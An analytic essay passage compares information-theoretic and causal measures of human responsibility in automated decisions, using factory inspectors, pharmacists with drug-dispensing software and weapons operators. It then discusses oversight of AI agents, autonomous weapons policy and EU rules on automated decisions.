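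Randomising the light doesn't help here, because the coin tosser really does ignore it. In a causal sense, 100 percent is right, since the light had no effect on what happened to the parts, and an employer could fairly hold her responsible for every one she spoiled. But Douer and Meyer use the share to estimate how *meaningful* a person's involvement is, and nobody would call hers meaningful. They could reply that theoretical responsibility assumes a rational operator, who would not toss coins. However, much of a rational inspector's share is noise too, as we can see by considering the true state of the part, T.

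The numerator of the human share divides into

H(X|Y) = I(X;T|Y) + H(X|T,Y).

The first term on the right is the information her action gives about the part beyond what the light gives. The second is the variation in her actions that is unrelated to whether the part is defective. Counting only the first term gives the following results with the accurate aid.

| Inspector | Uncertainty about her action given the light (bits) | Amount that concerns the true state (bits) | Expected points per 100 parts |
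|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, d′ = 1 | 0.116 | 0.014 | 70.7 |
| d′ = 1, with cutoffs at −1 and +1 | 0.458 | 0.037 | 65 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| Perfect | 0.531 | 0.531 | 100 |

The coin tosser's share is now zero, and the perfect inspector's share is unchanged. Only about an eighth of the rational inspector's contribution concerns the state of the part, and the rest comes from errors in how she perceives length.

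The second row shows a weakness of this repair. Its cutoffs are roughly those of the students in the laboratory, who overruled the accurate aid too often. Their actions reveal more about the parts than the rational inspector's do, yet they score lower. When such a student overrules the light, the light is wrong about 40 percent of the time instead of the usual 12.5 percent. A supervisor who saw both the light and the student's choice could learn from that, but the factory just carries out the choice, which in these cases is wrong more often than right. An inspector who always gave the wrong answer would also score the same as the perfect one, because the amount of information about the truth doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it well.

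Riedl and Rosas apply a similar idea to people who work with a language model. They argue that a human–AI team is more than the sum of its parts only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Their evidence comes from a study in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well people answered questions alone and with an AI. Riedl and Rosas try to rule out the other three kinds of information one by one, which would leave only synergy.

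To exclude information unique to the AI, Riedl and Rosas look at questions the AI could not answer alone. People still did better on these with the AI than without it. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), which would be surprising if they were only copying answers. To exclude redundancy, Riedl and Rosas look at questions that were also hard for people. People changed their own wrong answer to a correct joint answer on 31 to 38 percent of the hardest questions, compared with 17 to 19 percent of the easiest.

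This is good evidence that people did more than copy, but weaker evidence about how much each side contributed. An AI that cannot solve a problem alone may still supply the decisive step. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if the AI merely prompts a person to recall something she already knew. They report that the AI gave no benefit to people with no ability to reason about what others think, but the interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70. The average gain on the questions the AI could not solve was 0.80 on what appears to be the same scale, so a sizeable benefit is still possible.

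Unlike the human share, a measure of information about the correct answer requires knowing that answer. A factory can measure its parts again, but the bail court had no comparable way to check its decisions. Counting only information about the correct answer also reduces the coin tosser's contribution to zero, even though she spoiled parts, which an investigator may need to know. A hospital or factory should count only this information, alongside the payoffs, when assessing whether a person's involvement improves decisions, but it has to count the noise as well when finding out who caused a bad one.

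## Does an operator who never overrides the aid still have control?

Suppose a hospital's software checks 1,000 drug orders and recommends dispensing 500 of them. A pharmacist sees each recommendation and has the final say, because the drug cabinet releases a drug only when she presses "Approve". If she approves exactly the orders the software recommends, anyone who knows the recommendations can predict all her decisions, so the human share of responsibility is 0.

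Her share would also be 0 if the hospital had disconnected her buttons and let the software run the cabinet. The logs would look the same, even though she could have stopped any order while the buttons were connected. Other measures of responsibility and power distinguish these cases, and they give very different results for the same pharmacist.

### Five fatal orders

Now suppose that 5 of the 500 recommended orders would kill the patient because the software missed an allergy. The pharmacist spots and refuses all five, and otherwise follows the software. She therefore stops 1 percent of recommended orders, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about her choice after a recommendation. No uncertainty remains when the software recommends against an order, because she never approves one of those. The conditional entropy is

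H(X|Y) = (0.5 × 0.081) + (0.5 × 0) ≈ 0.040 bits.

She approves 49.5 percent of all orders, so H(X) is almost exactly 1 bit and her share of responsibility is about 0.04, even though she prevented every death. Other ways of handling the same 500 orders give the following results.

| What she does with the recommended orders | Human share | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 0 | 5 |
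| Refuses the 5 fatal ones | 0.04 | 0 |
| Refuses 5 at random | 0.04 | 4.95 |
| Refuses 50 safe ones over faulty paperwork | 0.24 | 5 |

She gets nearly six times as large a share for refusing orders over paperwork as for the refusals that save five lives. This is because entropy depends on how often she refuses an order, not on what would have happened if she had approved it. Payoffs affect the theoretical responsibility that Douer and Meyer calculate only by changing which decisions a rational operator makes. If the decisions stay the same, multiplying the penalty for a mistake by a thousand leaves the share unchanged. Counting only the information that her choices carry about the patient, as in the repair discussed earlier, would reduce the share for the random refusals to zero but would still give the life-saving ones only 4 percent.

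Her share shrinks further if fatal orders are rarer. If they make up one in 10,000 recommended orders and she stops every one, her share is 0.0007. To value her judgement, a hospital should therefore also estimate the harm her refusals prevent, which in the first example is five deaths per 1,000 orders.

A log with no refusals is also weak evidence that she would never refuse. After 500 approvals in a row, her long-run refusal rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and at that rate her share of responsibility would be 0.026. If she would stop a fatal order but hasn't yet seen one, her log looks the same as that of a pharmacist who would approve anything.

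### Did her choice decide the case?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a single outcome that has already happened. They define an agent's degree of responsibility for it as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on what the agent did. An agent who did not cause the outcome at all scores 0.

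Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner wins by six votes to five, any one of the six could have changed the result, so N is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. Lagnado and colleagues apply the formula to the London siege. Each of the three marksmen scores 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold their fire for his shot to decide the outcome. The barrister, who would have lived if he had not aimed his gun, scores 1.

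When the pharmacist approves a fatal order, she scores 1, because the drug would have stayed in the cabinet if she had refused. Her score doesn't depend on how often she overrides the software or whether she read the order. She would score 0 if her buttons were disconnected.

An operator can score 1 without being solely responsible for a death. If she approves only what the software recommends, the death also depends on the recommendation, which scores 1 too. Lagnado and colleagues compare this with sentences for murder, which courts do not reduce merely because several people took part.

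The score doesn't measure blame either. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what she knew before acting. If the pharmacist knew that one recommended order in 100 was fatal but couldn't tell which, her degree of blame for approving this one is 0.01. They add that the law may consider what she *should* have known. By that standard, if the allergy was on her screen, her degree of blame would be close to 1.

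The formula can go wrong when one agent acts after seeing what another has done, as operators with a decision aid usually do. Suppose the cabinet automatically releases every order the software recommends and needs the pharmacist's approval only for the others. She approves a recommended order that turns out to be fatal. She could not have prevented the death, but she scores 1/2 because her approval would have been decisive if the software had not recommended the drug, even though she would not have approved it in that case.

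*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) illustrates this kind of problem with a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because he has seen the antidote, and the man survives. Standard definitions of causation count the antidote as a cause of his survival because he would have died if the coffee had contained only the poison, even though this assassin would never have poisoned it without the antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for the conditions under which each agent acts. In a simulated card game, correcting for this problem and a related one changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the attribution method.

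The result is more reliable for the pharmacist who has the final say. Her choice already decides the outcome, so the calculation can be done without assuming that the software did anything different.

### The power she doesn't use

The human share is calculated from the choices a person makes. Channel capacity covers the choices she *could* make. It is the largest amount of information that her choice X could carry to the action Z, over every possible way of choosing:

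C = max I(X;Z), taken over all distributions p(x).

For a recommended order, the maximum occurs when she approves and refuses equally often. The action would then have an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing her choice would remove all of it, so the capacity is 1 bit. She has this capacity even if she never refuses anything. If the buttons were disconnected, the capacity would be 0, and if the cabinet acted on only half of her refusals, it would be 0.32 bits.

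Researchers on artificial agents call this kind of capacity empowerment. It measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that potential. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own even with no wine to open, because they value being prepared. An agent with perfect control over N outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, and an agent whose actions have no effect has 0. Strictly, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses, so a pharmacist who could never find out whether the cabinet had responded to her command would have none, although she still controlled the cabinet.

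Capacity also doesn't reflect what is at stake, because it counts options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can let the person either flip seven switches unrelated to any goal or pursue the goals. The switches give a capacity of 9 bits and the goals only 3.7, so a robot that maximised capacity would choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach. Similarly, a cabinet that let the pharmacist pick one of eight label colours but never refuse a drug would give her 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the power to refuse.

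Capacity would also stay at 1 bit if an electrician swapped the wires of the pharmacist's two buttons, so that "Refuse" released the drug. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for how much information a person's behaviour gives about her goals. In one of their examples, it gives 0.9 bits both with a system that achieves what she wants nine times in ten and with a rewired one that never does. They conclude that guarantees about the power a person keeps must start from the probability that she would attain each goal if she pursued it. For the pharmacist, those are the probabilities that the cabinet withholds a drug when she wants it withheld and releases it when she wants it released.

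### The range of outcomes she can produce

Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, work directly with probabilities of outcomes. Their main application is climate change, where many agents act and some of the risks have no known probability. They call each way of settling what other agents and nature do a scenario. A person's influence in a scenario is

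the highest probability of the outcome that any of her strategies produces − the lowest.

The pharmacist's responsibility for what happens next is the largest influence she has in any scenario she can't rule out. If the outcome is the release of a drug, she can make its probability 1 or 0, so her influence is 1. If half of her refusals fail, she can only lower the probability to 0.5, so her influence is 0.5.

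| The pharmacist | Human share | Counterfactual responsibility for releasing one recommended drug | Channel capacity | Influence over the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Stops 1 percent of recommended orders | 0.04 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for every order | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Follows every recommendation, but half of her refusals would fail | 0 | 1 or 0, depending on whether a refusal would have worked | 0.32 bits | 0.5 |
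| Presses disconnected buttons | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

The human share is different for each of the first three pharmacists, but each of the other measures gives all three the same value. The pharmacist with working buttons has a human share of 0, as do the last two, but the other measures distinguish that pharmacist from them.

If the outcome is the patient's death instead of the release of the drug, the pharmacist's influence under Hiller and Heitzig's method depends on how the software's mistakes are treated. Hiller and Heitzig use known probabilities but don't consider how likely other people are to act in a certain way. Otherwise, each member of a firing squad could plead that somebody else would probably have shot the prisoner anyway. If the hospital knows that 1 percent of recommended orders are fatal and the pharmacist can't tell which, approving one carries a 0.01 probability of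 death and refusing it carries none, so her influence is 0.01. If nobody can put a probability on a mistake, her influence is 1, because there is a scenario in which this order is fatal.

Suppose also that some patients will die *without* the drug, and she can't tell them from the patients it would kill. Her choice still determines whether the patient lives in either scenario, so her influence is still 1, but neither button is reliably better. Hiller and Heitzig offer a stricter measure, called consistent influence. It takes the lowest probability of death that one strategy gives in any scenario and subtracts the highest that another gives, using the pair of strategies with the largest difference and counting a negative result as 0. Approving and refusing can each make the probability of death 0 or 1, so the difference is 0 − 1. Her consistent influence is therefore 0, because she has no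 dependable way to protect the patient even though she completely controls the cabinet.

They judge past actions separately, by the risk a person took. In this dilemma, one version of their measure assigns the pharmacist full responsibility whichever button she presses, and another always assigns her none. They see no reasonable way to avoid both results and think we have to choose between them.

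### Narrowing someone else's options

An agent can also influence what happens by taking options away from another agent. *Feasible action-space reduction*, a metric from Delft University of Technology, measures this directly. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced it for road users and other agents who share a space. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extended it from a grid with a few possible moves to continuous changes of speed and direction.

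Imagine a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. Let V(expected) be the number, or in the continuous version the volume, of moves that the pedestrian could make without a collision if the robot behaved as people normally expect. Let V(actual) be the same quantity given what the robot really does. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the robot's score is

[V(expected) − V(actual)] / V(expected),

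cut off at −1 and 1. If the pedestrian would have had ten safe moves and the robot leaves her four, it scores 0.6. A score of 1 means that it has left her no safe move, and a negative score means that it has made room for her. An agent that does what people expect scores 0 by definition, so the choice of norm matters a great deal.

Traffic needed its own measure for practical reasons. George and colleagues point out that general models of causal responsibility require too much computation when road users move at the same time and each can choose among infinitely many speeds and directions. Models built for traffic, however, often assign responsibility by the rules of the road without considering causation. Counting safe moves is a workable compromise, because a vehicle affects a pedestrian mainly by occupying space that she could have used.

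The original score fails when two agents block the same moves. If either one had stayed put, the other would still have been in the way, so both score 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by replacing the actions of a whole group with the expected ones. The two agents then get a positive score together. Scoring the three marksmen as a group would also be sensible.

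The measure is a poor fit for the pharmacist. She can still press either button after the software makes a recommendation, so the software would score 0 towards her even if its record made her afraid to ever refuse. It would score 0.5 if it unexpectedly stopped her from refusing, since refusing is one of her two options. If everyone expected it to block refusals, it would score 0 for doing so.

### Is an unused power worth having?

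Douer and Meyer reject using the 1/(N + 1) formula to design systems because it is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions, not to future cases. They could also defend a share of 0 for the pharmacist who never overrides. If the software is so reliable that a rational operator has no reason to refuse an order, as with the dairy operator's alerts, taking away her power to refuse would not change any outcome. Calling her fully responsible because she could have refused would blame her for not doing something she had no good reason to do.

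The opposing argument is that this holds only while the software fails in the ways, and at the rates, that the calculation assumed. Suppose an update makes the software double the doses it recommends. The pharmacist's share was 0 in every earlier log, but only her working "Refuse" button can now protect the patients. As in the corkscrew argument, she keeps the button for a situation nobody has met yet, and a model that assumes stable probabilities leaves that situation out.

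Douer and Meyer could include such failures in the calculation, but the share would barely change, and it wouldn't reflect how much stopping a failure is worth. Say the software handles 1,000 orders a day and fails this way on one day in 1,000, when 200 of its 500 recommended orders are lethal. If the pharmacist stops all 200 and follows every other recommendation, her share over the whole period is only 0.0025.

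The value of her unused power to override depends on whether she would notice the failure. On the same figures, the software would kill an average of 0.2 patients a day if nobody intervened. A pharmacist who stopped nine in ten of the lethal orders would save 0.18 lives a day, and one who stopped one in ten would save 0.02, but both have a channel capacity of 1 bit and full influence over the cabinet. The hospital would have to weigh the lives saved against the harm from any safe and necessary drugs the pharmacist refused by mistake.

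Douer and Meyer observe that designers often keep people in a system to handle unexpected events that those people may be unable to handle. A run of good advice can also make an operator less ready to object, as seems to have happened with the radiologists who rated mammograms. Anyone who argues for keeping an operator who never overrides the aid therefore needs evidence of what she would do when it fails. The hospital could get some by putting dangerous recommendations into a simulation and counting how many she stops.

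Part of the dispute disappears when we treat exercised influence, available influence and decisiveness separately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a similar distinction between the influence a person generates and the influence she could exercise. The human share measures how much influence an operator exercised, on average, under the conditions that produced the data. Channel capacity and Hiller and Heitzig's metric of influence measure how much was available to her, and counterfactual responsibility measures whether her choice was decisive in one case. The pharmacist who approves every recommendation has exercised no influence, although all of it was available to her and her choice was decisive every time. She controls the cabinet, but she controls what happens to the patients only if she can recognise an order she ought to refuse.

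## What follows for meaningful human control as AI becomes more capable?

Many rules on automated systems require a person to take part in each decision, in the hope of keeping the system under human control. Douer and Meyer think that simple demands of this kind can be "misleading and futile". Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control requires the person to have some causal responsibility for what the system does.
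2. The better the automation is compared with the operator, the smaller a rational operator's causal responsibility becomes.
3. The operator keeps the same duties, and other people still hold her answerable for the results.

If all three are true, a rule that keeps a person in the loop of a very capable system gives her duties and exposes her to blame, but gives her little influence. Douer and Meyer expect weapons to reach this stage. They think future systems will almost certainly be better than people at distinguishing combatants from civilians, estimating the risk of harming civilians, and reacting quickly. An operator who contributes little to such a system may lose interest or interfere more than she should in order to stay involved. Either would make the system perform worse.

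Douer and Meyer see three ways to respond as AI becomes more capable. We could make the systems fully autonomous and stop requiring a person in the loop. We could limit how far automation goes. Or we could let the systems improve and keep a person in the loop anyway, perhaps only to satisfy a rule. They don't recommend any of the three, but they warn that keeping people in the loop only to satisfy a rule may expose them to unjustified legal liability and lead them to blame themselves for outcomes they hardly influenced.

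### Control through reasons

Even if control requires causal responsibility, the operator may not need to be the one who has it, or to have it at the moment of decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of control that requires neither. It adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper turns these requirements into two conditions for automated systems, called tracking and tracing.

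A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an aid in the factory might reject the right parts only because this month's defective parts are darker.

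The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold her to account for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view, which they attribute to the philosopher Peter Asaro among others, that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they also don't accept that following today's military targeting procedures will always be enough, and they thought the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a battlefield.

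The human share and these conditions can give opposite results. The dairy operator who flushes a tank after every alert has a share of 0. But the dairy wants empty tanks flushed and full ones left alone, and 99.975 percent of alerts lead to that result. If an engineer at the dairy also understands how the sensor can short-circuit, the system plausibly meets both conditions. An inspector who tosses a coin for every part has a share of 1, but her decisions don't respond to the factory's reasons for rejecting parts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers traditionally judge control by the causal relation between a controller and a system, whereas the tracking condition concerns how closely the system's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons.

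A weaker version of Douer and Meyer's premise is probably true, namely that control requires some human causal responsibility. If a system would have behaved differently had someone's reasons been different, that person has normally influenced it, perhaps years earlier while designing it. But that person may not be the operator, so this doesn't imply that the operator's share must be above 0.

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. An inspector might want to save every usable part while the factory's owner wants no defect to reach a customer, and no setting of the aid can fully satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful human control may still serve bad goals. They also offer no scale for tracking, saying only that we may need to set a reasonable threshold for how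 reliably a system must respond to reasons. A regulator could calculate a human share from a log of decisions, but would have to test a system in many altered situations to find out which reasons it tracks.

### Moving the boundary

Another way to include designers and managers is to keep the ResQu formula but change which variables count as human. Douer and Meyer treat the aid's response criterion as part of the automation, so the people who chose it contribute nothing to the human share.

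Suppose the factory has no inspector, and a mechanical arm removes every part that gets a red light. Half of the parts are for an aircraft maker and half are for a toy maker. A manager sets the accurate aid's criterion to β = 1 for toy parts and lowers it to 0.03 for aircraft parts, because missing a defect in an aircraft part would be far worse. The light completely determines what the arm does, so the human share is 0 under the usual boundary.

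Now count the setting as a human variable, and condition only on the length the aid measured. The aid shows red for 42.5 percent of parts at the higher criterion and 78.6 percent at the lower one. For the 36.1 percent of parts whose measured length lies between the two cutoffs, the manager's setting decides whether the part stays or goes. Someone who knows only the length is therefore left with 1 bit of uncertainty about these parts and none about the rest, or 0.361 bits on average. The arm removes 60.6 percent of all parts, so the entropy of the action is 0.968 bits, and the manager's share is

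0.361 / 0.968 ≈ 0.37.

Moving one variable across the boundary raises the human share from 0 to 0.37, even though the machine and its actions are the same in both calculations.

However, the wider boundary has a serious gap. If the manager had years ago set the criterion to 1 and never changed it, her share would again be 0, because a constant has no entropy. Yet her choice would still change the outcome for 36 parts in 100 compared with the other setting. A rational inspector with d′ = 1 using the same aid goes against the light on fewer than 2 parts in 100. People make many of the most important decisions about an automated system only once, such as whether to buy it and what to count as a defect. To measure the influence of these decisions, we have to compare the choice people made with others they could have made.

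Some sociologists think that any boundary around individual people is artificial. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) discusses a boy called Noah who washes his hands compulsively. A study offers him a wristband that detects signs of stress and gently alerts him, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. Noah can't fully control his behaviour under stress, and his therapists depend on sensor processing they barely understand. If such devices spread, treatment routines, billing rules and patients' expectations will adapt to them. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises within the whole network rather than belonging to separate human or digital actors.

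A calculation for Noah and his wristband alone would leave out most of what matters. But people still have to decide how much stress should trigger the signal and check whether the signals help. A hospital can't work out whom to train for these jobs if it knows only that the network is responsible. It is more practical to calculate each group's influence separately and to state the system boundary with every result.

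The boundary matters even more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. If she approved every action, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save. If she only reviewed its overall record occasionally, she might discover too late that many small actions had added up to serious harm.

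Baum and colleagues propose that a person overseeing an AI agent exercise most of her control before it acts. She gives the agent a structured set of rules, constraints and values, with conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. Managers delegate in a similar way, but a new employee picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues and can talk over misunderstandings. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent can't be relied on to learn these expectations that way, so she has to write them down.

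Suppose the agent settles 98 of every 100 meeting requests alone, accepting half of them, and refers the other 2 to her. Under the usual boundary, her share of the decisions is only 0.02, even if her answers to those 2 are as unpredictable as a coin toss. But her rules determined how the agent handled the other 98, and the 2 it referred to her may be the only ones that matter much.

This arrangement is missing from Douer and Meyer's three options. The agent makes most decisions without a person in the loop, but people still do more than satisfy a requirement. Its weakness is that the rules cover only what the person writing them thought of, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an illusion of control. They also argue that the person who writes the rules is morally answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.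 Being answerable means owing other people an explanation, which is less than deserving punishment. If employers or courts ignored that distinction, they could turn her into a new moral crumple zone.

### What a person can still add

Douer and Meyer's second premise, that a rational operator contributes less as the automation outperforms her, is sound for the kind of evidence they model. It can hold even if none of her evidence duplicates the machine's. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If one of them flags a person before the other has looked, the probability of disease rises to 6.5 percent. If the other then flags the same person, it rises to 83 percent.

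If treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 50 percent, a rational doctor treats a patient only when both she and the AI flag the patient. The formula then gives her a 0.46 share of the responsibility. Suppose the AI improves until it detects 95 percent of cases and wrongly flags only one healthy person in 10,000. When it flags a patient, the probability of disease is 74 percent even if the doctor found nothing. When it doesn't, her own flag raises the probability to only 0.3 percent. She should therefore follow the AI every time, so her share is 0, even though her evidence is as good as before and the AI still doesn't have it.

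The doctor's share vanishes because her evidence is never more than moderately strong. But people often know things that are irrelevant in most cases and decisive in a few. For example, a patient at the counter might tell a pharmacist about an allergy that isn't in the record. If this happens with 1 percent of the orders that the software recommends, and the pharmacist otherwise follows its advice, her share is 0.04. It stays at 0.04 however well the software learns to use the record, and would fall only if the software gained access to what patients say at the counter. For this kind of knowledge, the second premise holds only if the automation gets new sources of information as well as greater skill.

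In Amin and colleagues' model, people count evidence twice when they and the AI both have it. The model measures this overlap as the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has.

The model gives the exact points at which the best arrangement changes. The figures below assume a person who ignores the overlap and whose own clues are worth exactly as much as what everyone knew beforehand.

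| Overlap | The AI helps her once it has | The AI does better alone once it has |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any clues at all | 2.6 times as many clues as she has |
| 45% | any clues at all | 1.5 times as many |
| 67% | 0.7 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| 85% | never | more than she has |

A person whose information overlaps little with the AI's remains useful beside a much better AI, even if she combines the evidence badly. If the overlap is large, her involvement does harm almost as soon as the AI performs as well as she does.

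A rational person would do better in every row. With an overlap of 25 percent and an AI that has 2.6 times as many clues as she has, she would reduce the AI's average squared error by about 4 percent. She would stop adding anything only when the AI had all her clues, which in this row happens when it has four times as many. Amin and colleagues say automation is inevitable as AI improves, but only if people keep using it in the same imperfect way. They suggest training people to recognise duplicated evidence and training AI to predict what people miss. Their model is purely theoretical, and they leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future work.

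People can also contribute values. Douer and Meyer found that an operator keeps a larger share of responsibility if she and the designers weigh mistakes differently. This is a reason to involve someone, but not necessarily an operator at the moment of decision. The manager who chose the aid's criterion for aircraft parts, for example, supplied her values in advance. Setting values in advance works less well when they vary from case to case. Patients may differ in whether they would accept a high risk of dying in surgery to avoid losing their voice, so a hospital could not set a threshold for them without asking.

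People may also help in unfamiliar cases, such as when a supplier changes the metal or an enemy changes tactics, but only if they notice the change in time. As *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, involving people doesn't guarantee that they will be effective, particularly if the system works far faster and at a far larger scale than they can.

### The price of a larger share

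If a very small share means that the person in the loop is there for show, a regulator might be tempted to require a minimum share. The factory shows what that could cost. It could raise the share of a rational inspector with d′ = 1 and the accurate aid in two ways:

| Change | Human share | Expected points per 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 70.7 |
| She overrules the accurate aid more often, with cutoffs at −1 and +1 | 0.47 | 65 |
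| She gets the less accurate aid and uses it rationally | 0.69 | 38 |

Both changes would satisfy a rule that required a share of at least 0.4, but both would also lead to more bad decisions. In a hospital or a war, those errors would harm patients or civilians. A factory could also raise the share without adding errors, by training the inspector to judge items more accurately or giving her information that the aid lacks, but the share alone wouldn't show which method the factory had used.

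Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the objection that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however good the machine is. People who hold this view can reasonably accept less accurate decisions to keep a person in charge. But requiring a high human share of responsibility is a poor way to achieve this, since an operator can raise her share by guessing.

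### Rules for weapons

Douer and Meyer designed their example weapon to comply with American and British policy at the time. British policy required human involvement before any offensive system could attack a target, and the US Department of Defense required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The operator in the example has the final say on every target, but her share of responsibility is below 0.10 if the weapon's classifier is three times as sensitive as she is and has a similar criterion.

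This shows that a weapon can satisfy the wording while its operator contributes very little, but such a weapon doesn't necessarily violate the purpose of the American rule, which covers the judgement of commanders as well as operators. A commander might decide where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. If the weapon keeps to those limits and the commander understands it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions could be met without an operator. A calculation that starts when the weapon detects an object would leave out the commander's judgement.

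The Department of Defense reissued its directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. The pressure to use AI has grown since then. In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). There is still no agreement on what the rules should cover or what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026) argues for updating the department's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

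International talks have made less progress. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Before a conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The talks take place under a convention ratified by 128 countries, any of which can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

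Even countries that want a treaty would have to decide what human control means in it. A requirement for an operator to approve each attack is easy to write and fairly easy to check, and it would rule out weapons that choose their own targets after launch. But an operator who approves everything could meet it. Limits on targets, area and duration would regulate the commander's earlier decisions, and would need tests of whether the weapon stays within them. A treaty could require both, along with evidence that operators can recognise the weapon's mistakes in the time they have, without setting a minimum human share of responsibility.

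### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to what the ResQu model measures. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when a person has explicitly consented, but she can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

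According to the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a company can't escape the article by having an employee sign off on whatever its software recommends. They consider a decision solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result. Human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

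A human share of 0 would be useful but not conclusive evidence that an employee had no such influence. A careful loan officer who examined every application and reached her own conclusions would also have a share of 0 if she happened to agree with accurate software each time. A share above 0 is even weaker evidence that an employee had such influence, because someone who reversed a few decisions at random would have one without having considered anyone's case. An authority would also need to know what the employee looked at, how long she spent on it and whether she gave reasons.

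The EU's Court of Justice has also broadened what counts as an automated decision. In December 2023, it ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it scores how likely someone is to repay a loan, if a lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to grant the loan. The agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that the lender's employee makes the final choice.

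The human share could help a court judge how strongly a lender relies on a score, but it should be interpreted carefully. Suppose a lender refuses 285 of 300 applicants with low scores and 35 of 700 with high ones. It departs from the score in only 5 percent of cases, which most people would call strong reliance. Its human share is still 0.32, because a few exceptions add a lot of entropy.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Baum and colleagues describe as a central safeguard, covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements mostly concern the influence a person *could* exercise. An overseer who never reverses an output may therefore comply fully, and a low human share of responsibility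 would not by itself indicate a violation. According to Baum and colleagues, setting an agent's rules in advance is arguably also in line with the article.

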